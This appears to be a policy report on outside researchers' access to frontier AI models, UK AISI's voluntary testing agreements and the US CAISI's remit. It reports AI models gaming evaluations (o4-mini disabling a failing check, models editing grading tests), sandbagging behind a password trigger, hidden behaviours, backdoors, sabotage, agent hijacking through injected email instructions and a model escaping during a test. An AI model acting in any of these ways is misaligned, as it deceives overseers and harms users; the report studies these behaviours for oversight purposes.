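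The usual labels for model access are too vague for a researcher to know which of these tasks they can do. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data in an intermediate "grey-box" category, and Brundage and colleagues count it as access "outside the box". A developer that promises grey-box access might therefore leave out fine-tuning, the method that exposed UK AISI's sandbagging models.

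### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can't study a model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who finds a failure can learn little from the output alone about how to repair it.

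Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Tests of its answers can find cases of flattery, but they can't show that there are no others. An auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model couldn't tailor its answers to a user's politics if they could establish that its internal activity contained no information about whether the user was conservative or liberal. That standard would be hard to meet. A capable model will probably represent a political view that a user has just stated, even if it never flatters anyone. And if a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't detect.

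Sheshadri and colleagues' results on AuditBench, the set of models with hidden behaviours, provide some evidence against the value of access to a model's internals. The investigating agent did best with black-box tools. White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, but they raised the average success rate on those models only from 40.2% to 46.9%. They gave almost no gain on models that had the same training against confession but had learned their behaviour from examples.

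But the three best tools needed more control over the input than a public chat interface gives. In these tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the model under investigation had to continue them as plain text, write the user's next message, or complete an answer that the helper had begun. A developer could offer this control without revealing any weights, so it may be one of the easiest improvements to make.

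The strongest case for deeper access is fine-tuning, which recovered hidden abilities in the auditing game after prompting had failed. Interpretability has a weaker record so far, partly because its methods raise false alarms. Outsiders have little chance to try those methods on frontier models, so it is hard to know how much better the methods would work there.

### Letting researchers in without letting the weights out

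Besides the theft of weights, developers fear that an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of this because companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. This is fair, but letting in auditors would still add to the risk. Export controls may also limit what foreign nationals can see, which could matter to a British institute studying American models.

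One solution is for researchers to work on the developer's premises, using its computers. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries working for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Non-disclosure agreements and monitored devices would reduce the risk of leaks. But the developer might be able to watch the researchers work, learn their tests and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that keep the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

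Another option is to let researchers run their own analyses remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A researcher might write the code on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. The developer would still have to control which results the researcher receives, because they could reveal the weights. For example, if one part of a network multiplies an input by a weight, a researcher who sees an input of 2 and an output of 6 can work out that the weight is 3. Real networks combine many inputs, but a researcher with enough readings could still solve for the weights.

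Secure enclaves may help here. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which software it is running. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The two sides agreed on the code, the enclave ran it, and only the authorised researcher received the results.

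The process took 28 minutes, of which computing took just over one. That is quick for a test that people will run many times unchanged, but an interpretability researcher may try hundreds of small analyses, each depending on the last. If agreeing on each analysis took as long, the discussions alone would take about 90 hours for 200 analyses. The trial also left the model's architecture visible, and larger systems could leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

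In August 2026, Google announced a double-blind trial with a commercial model, Gemini Flash Lite. Google could not see the test questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Singapore's AI safety institute was one of the partners and supplied some of its unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The trial addressed an important weakness of black-box testing, because a developer can't train on questions it never sees, but it did not let outsiders study the model's internal activity.

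Money and staff are also obstacles. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one with continuous access and specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. These audits would cover a company's practices as well as its models. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or campaign for auditing, so they have an interest in wider access but are also well placed to know what it costs.

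Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of their filters without great risk. This seems reasonable, since OpenAI has let ordinary customers fine-tune some of its models without giving them the weights. Secure access to a model's internal activity will need more work.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so researchers don't need permission to fine-tune it, examine its internal activity or publish what they find. The model also stays available, so others can repeat the experiment years later, whereas a company may withdraw or change a closed model.

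Open weights don't necessarily come with training data. Meta released the weights of Llama-3.3-70B, which UK AISI used for its sandbaggers, but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and checkpoints for its Olmo models along with the weights, which makes them much better for tracing a flaw. UK AISI used two Olmo models in its study of reward hacking.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which can matter because models can change substantially in that time. Claude models, for example, became much better at recognising UK AISI's simulations in the eight months to July 2026. Research on open models often lags further because researchers need models they can afford to train repeatedly. Llama-3.3-70B was already a year old when the auditing game that used it appeared.

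Some findings carry over despite this gap. There is no reason to think a more capable model would be worse at hiding its abilities than UK AISI's sandbagging models were. If harmless verbal habits can make a probe on an open model give wrong results, evaluators should check for the same problem before they trust a probe on Claude. Attacks can also transfer. Casper and colleagues cite text that researchers designed to break open models but that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

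Successful defences are less certain to carry over, because a more capable model might resist a method that works on Llama. Rates of misbehaviour carry over least, because even frontier models given the same task can differ widely, as Anthropic's replays of the attempted supply-chain attack showed. A government therefore can't use experiments on an open model to predict how a particular closed one will behave.

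## Voluntary access agreements and their interruption in 2026

UK AISI has no legal right to the access alignment research needs. It can test closed models before release only because developers agree. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked two of the most important developers to hold back their new models until American officials had looked at them.

### From the Bletchley promise to standing agreements

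At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, AI companies voluntarily agreed to safety tests of their models before release. Within months, Politico reported that the institute could not get some developers' models for these tests. The Commons science committee, which Greg Clark then chaired, raised the reports as a concern, according to Computer Weekly.

The institute published its first test results in May 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, they came from an exercise in April on models that were already publicly available. The public could not tell from these results whether developers had kept their promises, since the institute may have tested other models in private. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a blog post from the same month, argued that the British approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and called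 for statutory powers to replace it.

Access then improved a good deal. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that developers including Google DeepMind already gave the institute recent models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, described its agreements with the major developers as "long-standing arrangements". The AI Security Institute's home page also lists a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum normally records what both sides intend to do and is not legally enforceable.

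An access agreement has to settle when the institute receives a model, who may know about it, and whether the developer can comment on the findings before publication. Timing varies, and the institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Despite confidentiality, the institute has named the models it criticises. Anthropic and OpenAI have collaborated beyond testing by sharing the known weaknesses of their filters. But it is impossible to tell from published results whether a developer has ever delayed a finding or persuaded the institute to soften it.

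### What happened in 2026

In April, Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Mythos Preview. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and had it attack "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The institute also worked with Mythos 5 in the summer.

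Earlier in the year, Bloomberg reported, the US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the access that governments want, which is to see a model before anyone else, from the access that independent evaluators need to check its safety. UK AISI is hard to place in either category because it does an evaluator's work, but to American officials it is part of a foreign government.

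Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

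De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. So at the beginning of September, OpenAI was still sharing its most capable model with the institute.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior administration official, whom Politico did not name, said that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every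 new frontier model". The next day a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

No one confirmed the request on the record. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies, as quoted by Business Standard. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before the report and argued on the trip that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

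The unnamed American official's account is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American reviewers finished with that model early enough to leave the institute some time before release. If they did, a rule that American reviewers go first would delay British testing but not always prevent it. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks (30 working days) before launch. If American reviewers take 20 of those days, the institute has 10, half of what the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. If they take all 30, the institute has no time to test the model before launch, even though nobody has formally refused it access.

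On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan privately lobbied for it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the report and adds that the White House's order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but the order would then have existed more than three weeks before Politico heard of it.

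The next day, according to The Indian Express, Narayan publicly confirmed that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but did not list all the others. Google, which makes Argon, was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so testing Argon doesn't show that the restriction on those two had ended. When reporters asked about access more generally, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

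*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual interruption could have been longer or shorter. Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks by the time of Narayan's statement.

There is better evidence that OpenAI continued to cooperate. On 1 December UK AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Both models ran with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and succeeded in every completed run. The institute plans to test other companies' models on the same network. Its most recent published comparison with an Anthropic model in these attacks is still with Mythos Preview, from April.

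Even a short interruption matters, because an institute that misses one generation of models may spend months building tests that the next generation solves easily. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Zero Energy, the test in the December results, took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

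### What the institute gives up for early access

If an institute with early access to a model finds a prompt that gets round its safeguards, it should tell the developer and wait for a fix before publishing, because criminals could also use the prompt. But a developer could use the same arrangement to hold back an embarrassing conclusion until after a launch. A sensible agreement would let the developer ask for dangerous details to be removed and correct factual errors, but leave the conclusions and the publication date to the institute.

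UK AISI's record on this is fairly good. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan expressed confidence about future access, it published the finding that Mythos 5 kept targeting a real person even after researchers had corrected its supposed mistake. The timing suggests that pleasing Anthropic was not the institute's main concern. Still, its published findings are a poor guide to any it withheld.

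Working closely with a developer can improve an institute's research but make it harder for the institute to stay independent. For example, UK AISI built its sabotage tests around an Anthropic tool and the unusual reactions of early Claude models. Without Anthropic's help, the simulations would probably have been less realistic. But if Anthropic has overlooked some kind of sabotage, an institute that starts from Anthropic's tools and suspicions may overlook it too.

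Voluntary testing also gives an uneven picture of the industry. Suppose four companies make equally flawed models, and two let the institute test them. The institute finds a serious flaw in both tested models and publishes its findings. Newspapers then report that the two cooperating companies made dangerous models, while the other two companies escape criticism. Almost all of UK AISI's published sabotage results concern Anthropic's models. This is a sign of Anthropic's openness and is not evidence of whether its models are worse than other companies' models.

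The public then depends on the other companies' disclosures. In August 2026, Meta revealed that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service during a badly configured test. The security firm Irregular ran the test, according to eWeek. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, because UK AISI can download them without asking. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models is therefore becoming a somewhat better substitute for early access, at least for measuring capability.

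Even a willing developer cannot provide access if its own government objects. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," Narayan said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." Britain has no major frontier developer under its own jurisdiction, so it cannot replace research on American models with research on British ones.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should respond by doing more work that needs nobody's permission. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers, develop Inspect (its open-source evaluation software, which several other national institutes use), and study ways to verify AI systems and trace what agents do. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, although it had already become one through the Alignment Project. Alignment theory and work on model organisms don't need permission either, but neither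 can replace a sabotage test on a model that a company is about to release.

### The defence of voluntary access

The main argument for the present system is that it gets results. Narayan, quoted in Computer Weekly, has defended it by saying that officials working directly with developers can find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Companies have good reason to welcome this help, since a flaw costs much less to fix before a launch than after a scandal.

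Voluntary arrangements can also change quickly. When a new kind of test requires a model without its filters, the institute can ask for one, whereas under an access law it would have to wait for new rules unless the existing ones covered the request. A company that trusts the testers may also tell them things early on that no law would require it to disclose. For example, if a law required developers to provide a working copy of a model for 20 days, a resentful developer could comply fully without ever mentioning that the model behaves oddly when it runs several copies of itself.

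Making access compulsory would also do less than it might seem to address the events of September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose chairman received de Zoete's letter, acknowledges in its report on AI safety that most advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If American law forbade a company to share a model with foreigners, British law could not make sharing it legal. Parliament could instead make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the company a strong commercial reason to cooperate and the American government some reason to allow it. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a condition on British sales would not have applied to it.

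### The case for legal powers

Supporters of legislation reply that trust is of little use if a company can withdraw it whenever the stakes rise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The MPs praise UK AISI's work, but point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees.

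This last gap is easy to overlook because much of the argument concerns access, but access does not ensure that developers act on what an institute finds. An institute could test a new model, find that it hides sabotage in one run out of 50 and recommend a delay, and the developer could still release it. Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

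The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or block a release, and suspend a service whose risks its owner cannot control. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.

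ControlAI, a campaign group, would make the institute the regulator, which would avoid the need for a second body with the same scarce expertise. But a company might tell the institute's scientists less if they could stop its launch. The committee's plan keeps the scientists somewhat separate from the enforcer, though perhaps less than it appears, since a developer would know that anything it told the institute might become evidence for the regulator. For a similar reason, many countries keep aviation accident investigation separate from enforcement so that pilots will admit mistakes.

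The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also raises pre-market testing by regulators in its discussion of problems with existing protections. The government has been slower to commit itself. In July, Narayan said only that legislation could eventually form part of its approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling in October to agree how far the rules should go. When Burnham set out his four guardrails on 30 November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's independent evaluation, but the Prime Minister's Office announcement mentioned no power to insist on it.

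The EU already has some legal powers over access to AI models, and on 10 November the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. These examples weaken the claim that governments can get access only through voluntary cooperation, but they do not yet show that a medium-sized country can enforce such a rule against a developer whose own government opposes it.

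The two approaches may work best together. A legal right of access that officials rarely use would let the institute require access if a company stopped cooperating, and would protect a cooperative company from rivals that refuse testing to save time. Daily work could remain as informal as it is now. The law would need to cover models that companies use internally or offer only to selected customers, because the voluntary system has already failed for those models.

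### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it publicly, so the sabotage that UK AISI looks for could happen before the institute tests the model. An embedded evaluator would address this by working inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and people, instead of waiting for a finished model.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators of this kind in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

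Four days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that the companies' voluntary commitments were a step forward but would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They called for mandatory audits by independent bodies. One signatory, FAR.AI, had helped UK AISI run its auditing game and so knew from experience how much an audit depends on what the auditors are allowed to do.

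Anthropic has since asked for legal requirements too. In October it showed American lawmakers a draft bill that would require developers to let independent evaluators routinely review their models. The bill would also let the government block a release that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei again asked Congress to require embedded evaluators. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. By then, 11 weeks after the first essay, the United States had a voluntary accord but no new laws.

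Amodei also wants to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train the next one, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He meant this as protection against AI that improves itself too quickly, but the wait could also let evaluators run experiments that UK AISI had no time for in its few days with Sonnet 4.5.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to burden their competitors. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to house evaluators, while small firms that make many custom models cannot. The cost is real, and Anthropic, which had become a public company two weeks before the second essay, does have a commercial interest in the rules. But lawmakers could limit the duty to the few companies that train the most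 capable models. Smaller models would then have no embedded evaluators. This worries safety advocates, who point out that users can download some of these models and remove their safeguards.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also become too sympathetic to its staff, as has happened with resident supervisors at banks. The value of the arrangement depends largely on who employs the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and whether they may publish their findings or warn a government about them. Evaluators whom the company pays and can dismiss would see more than UK AISI does but might be less free to disclose what they find.

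Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a stronger version, in which evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. UK AISI would be an obvious candidate, since it has more experience of testing these companies' models than most of the other institutes. But the restriction that Bloomberg reported earlier in the year applied to foreign nationals, which would include British scientists working in San Francisco. If the US government applied a similar rule to embedded evaluators, UK AISI could not use the access that companies had promised without that government's agreement.

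## The limited alignment role of the US institute

The US government's own testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. A rule that kept British scientists away from American models would not apply to them, so CAISI is better placed than UK AISI to see the newest American models. But it does far less to find out whether those models are aligned.

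### From safety to standards

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In its May 2024 strategy, the institute promised to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluation and mitigation, and do technical research, a remit broad enough to include alignment. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led alignment research at OpenAI and was one of the three people who proposed debate. But his job was largely to test models for capabilities that might threaten national security.

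In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and UK AISI then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together. These tests mostly measured what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development, not whether they would misbehave unprompted.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, acting on President Trump's direction according to NIST (2025). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie nevertheless welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. This was largely right about the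 testing, which continued, but the institute lost its general brief to study AI safety. It had never built an alignment programme like the British one, so the change mainly took away its chance to start one rather than any existing work.

The institute got its third name after Trump ordered federal agencies, on 29 September 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes him as explaining that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." By 16 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because of the order. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one,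 and agencies need not alter historical documents, so CAISI's earlier publications still carry the shorter name.

### What the mandate covers

The latest name change barely altered the mandate. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those in ETCentric's 2025 *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also compares American systems with foreign ones and opposes foreign regulation it considers burdensome to American technology.

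CAISI's mandate does not list alignment among its duties. The nearest item is a duty to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but this applies only to adversaries' systems. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears, much as the password did in UK AISI's sandbagging models. A method that found a backdoor in a Chinese model might also find one in an American model, though CAISI is not required to look for one there.

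The word "demonstrable" also favours capability tests. If a model can write malware, a tester can show an official the malware. It is much harder to demonstrate that a model has a hidden goal or would sabotage its successor. The risk from agents that exceed their instructions is easier to demonstrate, since the attacks of July 2026 showed that such agents can affect real people and companies.

CAISI's published work largely follows the mandate. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and it later assessed another, GLM-5.2. It has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, and it has a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that tested secure enclaves with UK AISI. In March 2026 it published a report on how to monitor AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review. NIST (2026) lists incident monitoring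 and field studies among the methods on which people wanted more guidance.

Some of this work comes close to alignment. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes the original institute's study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a company asks an agent to summarise its email, and one message contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it oversteps its owner's limits, but because of an attacker. Alignment researchers also worry about an agent that would forward the invoices with no attacker involved.

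CAISI took up the wider subject of agent security in early 2026 by asking the public what it should consider. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, urged CAISI to address the threats from agents that companies use internally, and above all from the automation of AI research. UK AISI's directors raised the same concern with the Prime Minister in November.

CAISI moved somewhat in this direction in October, through voluntary guidance it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's limits or human oversight. This is close to the unsanctioned behaviour that UK AISI measures. But the guidance is about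 how a company should prepare for and respond to such behaviour, not why models do it or how to train them not to.

### Counting successful cheats

The study most relevant to alignment came from Hamin and Edelman of CAISI in November 2025. They searched old records of the centre's tests for cases in which a model had cheated. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

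CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool that gave each one to three language models. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the models received the intended solution and a list of the kinds of cheating likely on that test, with examples of what to count and what to exclude. Each model rated its confidence in a suspected cheat from 1 to 10, and the study reported cases where the average was at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

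| Test | How models cheated | Successful cheats, as a share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software repairs | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Made the code pass the checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version), 15 tasks | Crashed a server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

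These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cheating. The rates also differed greatly between models. Five models attempted each of the 498 software repairs once, producing 2,490 logs. Both cases of looking up later code came from OpenAI's o3, and all five cases of defeating the checks came from o4-mini. The rate of defeating the checks is therefore 0.2% overall, but 1% for o4-mini and zero for the others. In one of these cases, a check in a program was failing because of a bug, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

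The high rate on CVE-Bench probably reflects the test's design more than the models' behavior. Models had to exploit a specific known flaw in a server's software, but in some cases the automated marker checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o passed one task by flooding the server with random data until it went down. Several models from two companies found loopholes, often in the same few tasks.

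Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, according to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret text in a hacking puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts at the puzzle, but none guessed correctly. Guessing is a mild form of cheating, and a person who was stuck might do the same. Five of the same models also edited the tests used to grade their software repairs, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

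UK AISI's later study found that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. Because this figure includes failed attempts and comes from different tasks, it does not show that models had become worse since CAISI's study. The British researchers also examined whether models admitted to cheating. CAISI did not consider what the model understood. In NIST's *Background* to the CAISI study, CAISI called models' willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction a "separate and important issue", but said that what matters for a measurement is whether the evaluator's intent was violated.

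That choice makes sense for a measurement agency. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly, and one gets credit for three more by cheating. A buyer who sees scores of 63 and 60 will think the cheating model is more capable, whether or not it knew it was breaking the rules. An alignment researcher needs to know if it did, because a model that misunderstood the task needs clearer instructions, while one that understood and cheated anyway may need different training.

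CAISI had let models use the internet during the software test so that they could install the programs they needed, and o3 used the connection to find the answers. Hamin and Edelman recommended closing such loopholes and putting clear rules in the prompt. Clear rules might have prevented some of Mythos 5's attacks on real targets in UK AISI's tests eight months later, though probably not all, since GPT-6 Astra later attacked simulated targets that its instructions had excluded.

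### Money, staff and influence

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The Associated Press's later figure of about $10 million a year presumably leaves out the loan. By Transformer's count, UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which would put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people. The Alignment Project, a single British grant fund, is worth more than twice CAISI's funding for the year.

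A team of 30 could still do some good alignment research, since the red and blue teams in UK AISI's auditing game had only three or four people each. But CAISI's staff has to cover hacking, biology, Chinese models, federal purchasing and standards, and a study of sabotage would take people away from work explicitly listed in its mandate.

CAISI also has little control over who leads it or what it publishes. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST's website has since listed the assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, so the halt may not have been complete or permanent.

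Developers' reports suggest that CAISI also had less effect on the models than UK AISI did. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is imperfect because CAISI may have reported problems privately. But vulnerabilities are security faults, which fall well within CAISI's mandate, so a narrow remit can't explain the difference.

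The administration's priorities also favor a limited alignment role. The federal government's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website describes a race that "we intend to win", and an Associated Press article carried by WSOC-TV says Trump has made beating China in AI a top priority for both security and the economy. A government trying to win a race benefits from knowing how far behind DeepSeek is, whereas a finding that an American model sabotages research might delay that model's release. But a government could care about alignment for competitive reasons alone, because a country gains little from having the most capable agents if they ignore the limits their owners set.

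### Agreements and reviews of new models

CAISI had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department deleted the description of them from its website without explanation. The deletion makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies promised, but it doesn't show that the agreements ended, and such agreements remain part of CAISI's mandate.

The agreements also give CAISI no say over what happens after a test. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations had little influence.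 CAISI was also only marginally involved when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

It is less clear what role CAISI had in the American review of new models, which delayed British testing in September. The request to the companies came from the White House, not from CAISI. An executive order also provides for classified testing of frontier models and the selection of "trusted partners", whereas CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which could handle classified work. CAISI therefore probably contributes expertise to these reviews without running them. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because no established criteria existed.

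There is also no sign that these reviews look for misalignment. A review meant to keep American systems secure might find that a model can break into a power company's network but miss that it conceals sabotage when it takes over another model's work.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he changed the terminology, Trump also signed an accord with leading AI companies that does mention alignment. The accord has four parts, as reproduced in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Each company is to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and a board committee is to oversee the process.

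The accord is voluntary and gives CAISI no stated role. The companies do the monitoring and choose their auditors. They have no common test, so a company could satisfy the accord's first part by counting the security alerts its agents set off, which would miss a model that misbehaves only when it expects no one to notice. Someone has to decide what counts as adequate alignment monitoring, and CAISI would be the natural candidate because it already writes guidance on how to evaluate models.

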